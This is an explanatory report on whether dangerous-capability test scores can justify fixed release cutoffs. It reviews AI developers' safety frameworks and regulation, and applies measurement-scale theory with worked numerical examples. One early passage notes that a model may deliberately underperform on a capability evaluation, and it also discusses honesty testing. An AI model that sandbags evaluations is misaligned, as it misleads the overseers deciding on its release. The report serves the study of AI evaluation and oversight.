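# Can dangerous-capability scores support fixed thresholds for deployment decisions?

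## How test scores enter decisions to release an AI model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. Developers run these tests before they release a new model, and sometimes during training. Governments and independent testers run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, with what safeguards, and in some cases whether to continue developing it.

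People often use "threshold" for two different things that link a test to a release decision. A capability threshold describes in words an ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, such as "can significantly help a person with a science degree to make a biological weapon". A cutoff is a test score that someone treats as showing whether a model has reached a capability threshold, such as "answers 80% of the questions in a virology test correctly". The largest developers mostly publish capability thresholds without specifying cutoffs.

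### From a task to a decision

The process starts with threat modelling. Specialists set out how an attack might unfold and which steps most attackers would fail at, and the developer then chooses tests relevant to those steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this process in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of its members' practices.

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, listed the hacking test Cybench among the tests in its risk framework. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. In each challenge, the organisers hide a string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a contestant who breaks in can read it. The developer gives the model a set of tools and lets it try. The choice of prompts, tools, extra training and computing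 budget is called elicitation, and it affects the result a good deal. A model may also fail because it refuses the task or deliberately underperforms, and the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check for both before they conclude from a low score that the model lacks the ability.

Suppose the developer decided beforehand that solving 30 of the 40 challenges would be the sign of a dangerous attacker, and the model solves 26, a score of 65%. The developer concludes that the model lacks the ability described in the capability threshold and releases it with ordinary safeguards. This conclusion is called a rule-out, meaning a judgment that a model is below a capability threshold, made with enough confidence to act on.

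Only the cutoff connects the count of 26 on Cybench's forty puzzles to the conclusion about what the model could do to a hospital network or a power company. Nothing in Cybench determines where that cutoff should be.

Developers can use test scores in release decisions in several ways. They can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe enough to release, which the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The older model's score then serves as the cutoff. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory technique, and the cutoff is the score at which the model counts as supplying that skill. In a threat simulation, novices work through a mock version of the harmful task, some with the model and some without it. The cutoff would be some amount of uplift, the gain from having the model. Question sets are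 quick to run but give limited insight into what a model can do. Studies with human participants take much longer but measure something closer to the actual harm. Developers therefore tend to reserve these slower studies for models they cannot clear with a simple comparison.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Developers publish their capability thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and described the thresholds as capability levels that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

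Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a typical case. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. One of its thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could let a well-funded team do work on novel weapons that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Neither description includes a test score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

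Anthropic's policy used to be more specific. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the first version (2023) matched capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. That version also prescribed evaluations in advance, with a sixfold buffer between the model under test and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the prescribed evaluations and the buffer in October 2024. According to its changelog, tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or signal danger too early, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), the company could still deploy a model only if the model was far enough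 below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) moved further from such binary thresholds. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

Applying a threshold defined in words takes judgement, and Anthropic has been fairly open about how uncomfortable that judgement has become. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out now depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic said its finding on novel weapons for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, was much less clear than for previous models. It reached the same finding for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and deployed the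 related model Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards it had used before. The safeguards therefore depended on whether Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the threshold, and people made that judgement by weighing a range of evidence.

One of Anthropic's thresholds includes numbers. The company will regard AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The policy defines doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each increase 3-fold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two such years compound to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year.

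These numbers define the capability rather than a test score, so someone still has to estimate the rate of progress. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way. Even a figure of 2.00 would not have settled the question, because the policy also requires determining how much of the speed-up comes from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power.

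On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the course of the company's research. But they show that applying even a numerical threshold can require considerable judgment.

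Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, one report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold and another covers the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

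On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for its model Astra, citing both evaluation results and expert assessments. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and, in *Path to Astra*, designated Astra its first model at that level. The second announcement describes the level in words, as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. A single cutoff does not distinguish between being unable to rule out that a model meets a threshold and finding that it does.

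OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is changing. In May 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. These practices lean towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

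Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They mark the abilities at which a model could pose severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. The tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches a level. Google DeepMind (2025) combines them with what it calls holistic assessments, which end in an explicit judgement of whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April and the latest the company lists, added another type of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

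### xAI's two numbers

xAI came closest to publishing a fixed rule. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. It also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) kept both figures in the framework it issued at the end of December.

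The answer rate measures how reliably the model and its filters refuse, and MASK measures honesty, so neither figure is a cutoff on a dangerous capability. A model that knew everything about pathogens could still have an answer rate of zero. The MASK limit is also loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the pressured cases would pass. The same framework listed tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, including Cybench and the Virology Capabilities Test, but set no acceptance criterion for any of them. For cyberattacks, xAI relied instead on a qualitative comparison, saying that outside testers had found its models to be below the level of a human professional.

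xAI did not apply its numerical criteria very strictly in practice. A critic's post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's explanation that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concern because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. The published criterion had no exception for coding models. The critic also considered both criteria nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. That seems fair for the 1-in-2 figure but perhaps harsh for the limit on answer rate, since a low rate at least shows that a safeguard works on the queries tested.

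xAI's framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer includes either criterion (xAI, 2026). It refers to risk tiers and safety margins but gives no figures for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluations were.

### What European and Californian rules ask for

xAI's 2026 framework takes its vocabulary from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer defines its own measurable tiers for each systemic risk, allows a safety margin, and determines whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. The Code does not prescribe any test or passing score. METR (2025) turned the chapter into a template for companies, with sections for the acceptance decision, comparison with models that are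 similarly safe or safer, and estimates of when a developer's models will reach higher tiers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify models capable of catastrophic harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims.

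The Californian law defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm. As xAI quotes it, the definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Before the law applied, xAI used its own threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No evaluation reports its results in deaths or dollars, so a developer who wants to use test scores to show that a model does not pose a catastrophic risk under the law has to establish how those scores relate to harm.

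### The four claims behind a fixed cutoff

Under the hypothetical rule described earlier, a developer may release any model that solves fewer than 30 of Cybench's 40 challenges. Anyone who adopts this rule makes four claims.

1. **The score orders models by the relevant ability.** If one model solves 31 challenges and another 26, the higher scorer has to be the more capable attacker on real systems too. Some uses of a score ask for more than order, e.g. a statement that one model is twice as capable as another, and whether the numbers can bear that depends on the type of scale they form.

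2. **The cutoff matches a level of danger.** Thirty solved challenges must correspond to the ability described in the capability threshold, or lie below it by a margin that someone can justify. Had the developer chosen 20 or 35, there should be a reason why that would have been wrong.

3. **The error is small enough.** A second run, a different forty challenges or a better set of tools might turn 29 into 32. The rule works only if such swings seldom carry a model from one side of the line to the other, or if the developer has left room for them.

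4. **The number keeps its meaning.** A score of 29 next year has to indicate the same ability as a score of 29 today, even if the challenges have meanwhile leaked into training data and the software around the model has improved.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence, and any one can be false while the other three are true. For example, a test might rank every model correctly, with little error and for years, even though nobody knows the score at which danger begins. Comparing a new model with an older one avoids part of this problem, because the developer only has to show that the new model is no more dangerous than one already in use, not how much danger a given score represents. But the comparison depends heavily on the test ranking the two models correctly and on the earlier judgment that the older model was safe.

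## What ordinal, interval and ratio scales allow one to say

It takes less evidence to rank two models than to say how far apart they are. In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists worked out what each kind of claim requires, during a dispute over whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years without agreeing, mainly because its members meant different things by "measurement". The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had argued over, tried to resolve the dispute in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He argued that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind determines which conclusions people can draw from the numbers.

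### Scale types and admissible transformations

Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Ordinal, interval and ratio scales differ in how freely one can replace the numbers with others without losing information about the objects. Later writers call such a replacement an admissible transformation.

An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a mineral that scratches another gets the higher number. Talc is 1 and diamond is 10 on the usual scale, but any other numbers in the same order would record the scratching just as well. Every strictly increasing function is therefore an admissible transformation. For positive scores, these include square roots, logarithms and squares.

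On an interval scale, equal differences in number also represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit both have this property, but their zeros and units are conventions. Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The admissible transformations all have the form ax + b, where a is positive. Squaring is no longer admissible because it turns equal gaps into unequal ones.

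A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and weight do. The only admissible transformation is ax with a above 0, such as multiplying by 12 to convert feet to inches. Stevens treated counts of things such as eggs or pennies as a ratio scale too. Below all of these he placed the nominal scale, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | A statement that survives them | Example |
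|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | "A is higher than B" | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b, with a above 0 | "The gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D" | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | ax, with a above 0 | "A is twice B" | Length |

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, formalized this idea by defining a statement about measurements as meaningful if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true. In their example, yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the highs are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. "Today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is thus true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, and no experiment on the weather could show which scale is right. The ratio of two temperature differences, however, is the same on both scales. If the highs on three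 successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

"Meaningless" is a technical term here. Once a speaker names the unit, the statement about 1.10 is true or false like any other, but it is partly a statement about Fahrenheit. Similarly, "Model A solved twice as many Cybench challenges as model B" is meaningful because a count of challenges has a true zero. "Model A is twice as capable an attacker" is about capability, and we may be able to infer only which model is more capable from the count. Going from 10 solved challenges to 15 could take a small improvement in capability if those five are easy, while going from 35 to 40 could take a very large one. To classify a score, one therefore has to specify what it is supposed to measure.

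### Why a single cutoff needs only order

The statement "Model A reaches the cutoff" is meaningful even on an ordinal scale, where scores only rank models by ability. A model with score x reaches the cutoff c when x ≥ c. For any strictly increasing function f, x ≥ c exactly when f(x) ≥ f(c), so applying f to both the scores and the cutoff doesn't change which models reach it.

In the earlier example, a model solved 26 of Cybench's 40 challenges and the cutoff was 30. As percentages, these numbers become 65 and 75. Squaring the original numbers gives 676 and 900. The model stays below the cutoff in both cases, provided the developer transforms the cutoff along with the score. If the developer switched to percentages but kept the cutoff at 30, the same model would score 65 and be far above it. Someone would probably notice that mistake on Cybench, but it would be easier to miss if a test's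 publisher rescaled the scores between versions.

Order is also enough for somewhat more complicated rules. A developer can set several cutoffs on one test to create tiers, or require extra safeguards if a model reaches the cutoff on either a hacking test or a biology test, because each comparison is still within one test. A safety margin also requires only order, since "at least four challenges below 30" means a score of 26 or less, which is the same as a cutoff of 27. But if the developer claims that four points give the same protection on a different test, or elsewhere on the same test, the claim depends on equal intervals.

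However, order alone cannot determine where the cutoff should be. The derivation also assumes that the scores rank the models correctly on the ability that matters.

### What differences, ratios and averages need

Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 28 on a test. The gains are 10 and 8, so progress appears to be slowing. If the scores are squared, they become 100, 400 and 784. The gains are then 300 and 384, so progress appears to be speeding up. If the scores are only ordinal, nothing about the ability makes one description better than the other. A developer who extends a line through past scores to predict when a model will reach the cutoff also relies on equal intervals.

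Ratios between scores are meaningful only if the scale has a true zero, which rules out adding a constant to every score. A score of 26 is twice a score of 13, but it becomes four times as large if both are squared, as an ordinal scale allows. An interval scale doesn't allow squaring, but it does allow adding 10 to every score, which lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.6.

Averages cause the most trouble in practice because people compute them so readily. Suppose two models take two tests:

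| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average score | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 81 | 48.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | about 6.7 |

Model A scores 16 and 81 on two tests, and model B scores about 45 on both, so A has the higher average. Taking square roots preserves the order of the models on each test, so on an ordinal scale the new numbers are as good as the old ones. But the square roots of A's scores are 4 and 9, which average 6.5, while B's are both about 6.7, so B now has the higher average.

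Rescaling the scores can change which models exceed a cutoff on the average. If the cutoff is 47, A is above it and B is below. On the square-root scale the cutoff becomes about 6.86, and both models are below it. No other cutoff can restore the original result, because B's average is now higher than A's. Converting the cutoff along with the scores therefore preserves the classification on each separate test, but not necessarily on the composite.

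The reversal depends on each model scoring higher on one of the tests. If A had scored higher on both, every average with positive weights would put A ahead, no matter which increasing function one applied to each test's scores.

For the average to be meaningful, the two tests need a common unit as well as equal intervals. Suppose both are interval scales, but the publisher of test 1 starts awarding three points for what used to earn one. A then has 48 on test 1 and 81 on test 2, B has 135 and 45, and their averages are 64.5 and 90. The change of unit alone puts B ahead again. Weighting a composite raises the same problem, since tripling the weight of test 1 has the same effect as tripling its scores.

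If both tests have true zeros, a developer could use the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. It is 36 for A and 45 for B. Multiplying all the scores on one test by a constant changes both means by the same factor, so the order stays the same. But adding 100 to every score on test 1 would put A ahead, so this remedy works only for ratio scales.

Averaging can cause problems even within one test. Suppose a model attempts Cybench three times and solves 22, 28 and 39 challenges. The average is 29.7, just under the cutoff of 30. Squaring the scores, which preserves their order, gives 484, 784 and 1,521. These average about 930, which is above the squared cutoff of 900. The median, 28, is below the cutoff either way, which is why Stevens accepted the median for ordinal scales but not the mean. The figure of 29.7 is a good answer if the developer only wants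 to know how many challenges the model solves on average, but it is a problem if the developer takes it to show the model's average level of ability.

### Why calibration is not a scale type

Stevens's scale types describe how the numbers on a scale relate to one another. They do not cover calibration, which ties those numbers to a quantity outside the test, such as the probability that a person using the model would succeed at a harmful task. A release decision may depend more on calibration than on anything in Stevens's classification. Stevens pointed out that scales of the same type can differ in accuracy and usefulness, and he treated bias and low precision as practical matters separate from his classification.

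If a kitchen scale reads 10% too high at every weight, its readings still form a ratio scale, because a bag twice as heavy gets twice the reading. But the readings are wrong if taken as the true weight in grams.

An ordinal score can still be well calibrated. If studies found that attackers succeeded 2% of the time with models that solve 20 challenges and 10% of the time with models that solve 30, someone who squared the scores could attach the same probabilities to 400 and 900 without losing any information. Because probability has its own ratio scale, the developer could also say that success is five times as likely at 30 as at 20, even though the scores don't support such a ratio between the models' abilities. Obtaining those probabilities is a separate and much harder task.

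Calibration can also correct a distorted scale. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, recount a thought experiment by the statistician John Tukey about a badly adjusted postal balance that ranks parcels correctly but distorts the ratios between their weights. Tukey thought it better to convert the readings back into weights that behave simply than to treat weight as something one can only rank. A set of known weights makes this conversion easy, but AI testers mostly lack anything similar. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that few try to trace their scores to an established outside measure.

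### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens then listed the statistics that suit each type of scale. He allowed medians and percentiles on ordinal scales, but means and standard deviations only on interval and ratio scales. According to Velleman and Wilkinson, textbooks turned this into rules, often with a chart for looking up the correct test. Stevens considered the scores of most psychological tests ordinal, so the rules, taken strictly, forbid averaging them. But he did not want to outlaw the practice. He granted that it often produced "fruitful results" and that the error depended on how unequal the intervals were.

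Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, was more critical of the rules. Lord (1952) wrote that his memorandum, *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, aimed to dispel a popular "libel" on test scores and the statistical work done with them. A year later he made the case with a story.

Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953) tells a story in which averaging labels yields useful evidence. A professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine, and the first-year students, who buy 1,600 of them, complain that theirs are too low. A statistician calculates that all the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the students' numbers have a mean of 50.3. For a random sample of 1,600, the typical error in the mean is 16 divided by the square root of 1,600, or 0.4,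 so the students' mean is ten such errors too low. A theorem that holds for any distribution puts the chance of so large a gap below 1 in 100. The professor objects that shirt numbers are only labels and can't be added, but the statistician replies that this makes no difference to the calculation. The professor then draws over a billion fresh samples, and only two have a mean as far from 54.3 as the students' was. The statistician had used a supposedly forbidden calculation to show that someone had probably tampered with the machine.

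Velleman and Wilkinson argued more broadly that the scale type of data depends on the question someone asks and is not a fixed property of the data. They describe a reception where the hosts handed out raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest used the number as a label, to check whether she had won. She then used it as a count, remarking that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room. One of the two authors, who held ticket 56, used it as a rank and concluded that he had come too early to win.

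They also argued that some data fit none of Stevens's types. A percentage has fixed ends at 0 and 100, so one cannot freely shift or stretch it as one can a temperature. This applies to AI evaluations, which very often report a percentage of correct answers or completed tasks. They also agreed with Tukey that Stevens's categories are too strict, because treating a measurement with nearly equal intervals as merely ordinal discards most of the information in it.

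The best reply to Lord came more than fifty years later, in Zand Scholten and Borsboom's *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (2009), which questions the story's assumption that the shirt numbers are only labels. Spectators use them as labels to tell players apart, but the statistician uses them to find out how strongly the machine is biased towards low numbers, and their mean measures that bias on an interval scale. To show this, Zand Scholten and Borsboom imagine combining two machines by drawing from each in turn, which gives a bias exactly halfway between the two. On this reading, the statistician's calculation follows Stevens's rule.

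Zand Scholten and Borsboom also replied to Velleman and Wilkinson that the number on a raffle ticket can be a label, an order or a count because it represents a different property each time, and that the theory of measurement that grew out of Stevens's work already allows for this. Robinson (1965) had traced much of the criticism of Stevens to a lack of clarity in his own position. Lord, too, conceded in 1954 that someone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about an ordinal property should use methods that rely on order alone. Zand Scholten and Borsboom note that hardly anyone cites this later article.

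The reply succeeds against Lord, I think most readers would agree, but it leaves a good deal of the practical objection standing.

 

Zand Scholten and Borsboom accept that researchers can almost never prove which type of scale they have, and that psychology would come to a stop if they had to. They ask researchers to commit to a type on plausible grounds and then check whether their conclusions depend on it. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend a similar approach in the opposite order, in which researchers analyse the data first and then ask whether it is reasonable to expect the type of scale that their conclusion requires.

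One can run this check on the two-test example by raising each score to powers closer to 1 than the square root's 0.5. Model A keeps the higher average for every power above about 0.72, and B leads below that. Someone with good grounds to think that the scores are only slightly distorted could therefore defend ranking A first, but someone who knows only the order of the scores could not.

In *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, Hand (1996) traced the dispute over Stevens's restrictions to two different aims. Under what he calls the representational theory, numbers must represent real relationships between objects, and Stevens's restrictions follow. Under the operational theory, the main aim is to predict, and a formula can predict well even if nobody understands why. On that view, a developer could also justify a cutoff on the average of two tests by showing that the average predicts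 attackers' success better than either test alone, without first proving that the tests have equal intervals. The evidence would have to come from outcomes outside the tests.

### Scale types in AI evaluation

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies Stevens's scale types to AI. A model's rank on a leaderboard is ordinal, since it shows which model is better but not by how much. Perrier suggests a hypothetical capability score as an example of an interval scale. The score would come from item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and task difficulty on one scale. Whether actual scores of this kind have equal units is a separate question. Training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales. These are the easiest to measure well, but Perrier acknowledges that it may not be clear what they imply about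 a model's capabilities.

Capability may not support even an ordinal scale. Such a scale requires that if model A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. It also requires that any two models can be compared. Perrier notes that one model may do better than another on some tasks and worse on others, in which case there may be no single order of general capability. A cutoff on one test can still work, but only for the narrower ability on which that test orders the models.

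Perrier also proposes that anyone who publishes a measurement should state which objects it covers, what numbers it uses, how the numbers represent the objects and which transformations leave the information unchanged. For the Cybench rule, the objects would be models with a specified set of tools and computing budget, ordered by their ability to attack real systems. The numbers would be counts of solved challenges, from 0 to 40. If the developer stated that every increasing function leaves the information unchanged, readers could see that the score supports the cutoff but not a straight-line forecast. The proposal is an outline for a research programme, and Perrier does not test it on real evaluations.

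Researchers have begun to build and check stronger types of scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* describes how people define a scale using familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and then establish whether differences or ratios on it are meaningful.

The order of steps in this 2026 paper matters because two reference points fix a scale's zero and unit but do not make the intervals between them equal.

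*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) includes a small test of whether a measure of AI ability forms a ratio scale. It uses a language model as the reference machine that sets the difficulty of each problem, then uses these difficulties to measure the ability of twelve other models. If the scale is a ratio scale, swapping the reference machine should change only the unit. The two sets of abilities should then be proportional, like temperatures in kelvin and rankine, which share a zero. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are linearly related but not proportional, because their zeros differ. The paper compares the two sets by their correlations and presents this as a side check. A high correlation is not enough to show that the sets are proportional. The fitted line must also pass close to the origin, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

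Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which cover toxicity, bias and other problems as well as dangerous capabilities. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. Many scales run from 1 to 5 or from A to F without any argument that each step adds a comparable amount of harm. Yu and colleagues add that continuous scores have the same problem, since cutting a toxicity score roughly in half, from 0.48 to 0.23, need not halve users' exposure to harm. They recommend that benchmark designers say whether their severity levels represent equal steps, steps that grow rapidly, or thresholds beyond which harm becomes catastrophic.

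Their demonstration, a benchmark on teenagers' mental health, shows how much can depend on that choice. It takes the four levels of a clinical instrument, numbered 0 to 3, and gives them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 based on expert judgement. Suppose one model fails five scenarios at level 1 and another fails a single scenario at level 3. With the experts' weights, the totals are 0.5 and 1, so the second model looks worse. With equally spaced weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the totals are about 1.7 and 1, so the first model looks worse. Both sets of weights preserve the order of the levels, so which model is rated more harmful depends entirely on the experts' judgement about the spacing.

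## When two scores rank the same models differently

A cutoff only requires scores that put models in order of ability. A count of solved tasks does this only if the tasks all depend on the same ability, or if the better model is better at every kind of task. Either way, the models must also be tested on the same mix of tasks.

### How the mix of tasks can decide the ranking

A hypothetical hacking test has 40 challenges, some in web security and the rest in cryptography. Model A solves 90% of web challenges and 50% of cryptography challenges. Model B solves 60% of web challenges and 80% of cryptography challenges. The developer has set the cutoff at 30 challenges solved.

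| Web challenges | Cryptography challenges | Model A solves | Model B solves | Reaches 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 27 + 5 = 32 | 18 + 8 = 26 | A only |
| 20 | 20 | 18 + 10 = 28 | 12 + 16 = 28 | Neither |
| 10 | 30 | 9 + 15 = 24 | 6 + 24 = 30 | B only |

Every row has the same models and correct counts, and only the designer's choice of challenges differs. In the earlier examples, averages reversed after squaring or a change of unit, but neither happens here. Each challenge type's share of the test acts as a weight, and A leads whenever web security makes up more than half the test.

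A model that is better at both types of challenge can still score lower if the two models are tested on different mixes. Suppose model C solves 70% of web challenges and 40% of cryptography challenges, while model D solves 80% and 50%. If C took the test when it had 30 web and 10 cryptography challenges, it would score 21 + 4 = 25. If D took a later edition with 10 web and 30 cryptography challenges, it would score 8 + 15 = 23.

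Publishers change which tests they include in their indexes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles a widely quoted intelligence index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current version, three on knowledge work and two each on coding, science and general ability. It lists another 14 as "legacy" evaluations. It makes sense to retire a test that every new model passes, but a cutoff set on one edition of such an index can't be applied to the next without further work.

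The ranking of leading models can also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version built only from software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Only Astra would therefore exceed a cutoff of 165 on the overall index, and only Fable 5.1 would exceed it on the software version. Someone worried about cyberattacks might prefer the software ranking, though neither index measures attacks on real systems.

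### One ability or several

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reads a score as a measure of capability assumes some theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Reporting the average number of correct answers treats all questions as equally informative. A single question on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may require factual recall, a grasp of language and several forms of reasoning at once, so a higher average doesn't show which of these abilities has improved.

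Unlike a simple count of correct answers, item response theory estimates ability from which questions a model gets right as well as how many. Some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. Two models that each solve 28 of 40 challenges can therefore get different ability estimates if one failed the challenges that separate test-takers best. The models would tie on the count, but only one might reach a developer's cutoff for estimated ability.

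Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills, which requires a rule for how the skills combine. Jo and Wilson describe two such rules. Under the first, a task requires every skill on its list. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Under the second, any one of the skills is enough, because there are several ways to solve the task.

This choice can determine which of models A and B ranks as more dangerous even when they solve the same number of challenges. On the test with 20 challenges of each type, both solve 28. If a real attack requires one success in web security and one in cryptography, and the two steps are independent, A's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B's is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so B is slightly more dangerous. If either success is enough, A's chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and B's is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, so A is more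 dangerous. The test results don't show which case describes a real attack, so threat modelling has to establish that.

A developer can check for this problem by scoring each type of challenge separately. If the models rank in the same order on every type, the mix has little effect on their ranking. If they don't, separate cutoffs are safer than one cutoff on the total. For example, a rule that flags any model solving at least 80% of either type would flag both A and B whatever the mix, provided each type has enough challenges to estimate the rate.

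### Pretraining loss and perplexity

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public over whether to base limits on pretraining loss, a measure that involves no tasks. Before a language model learns to act as an assistant, it is pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

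In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this figure over all the tokens in the text. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the figures would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss would be 1.39.

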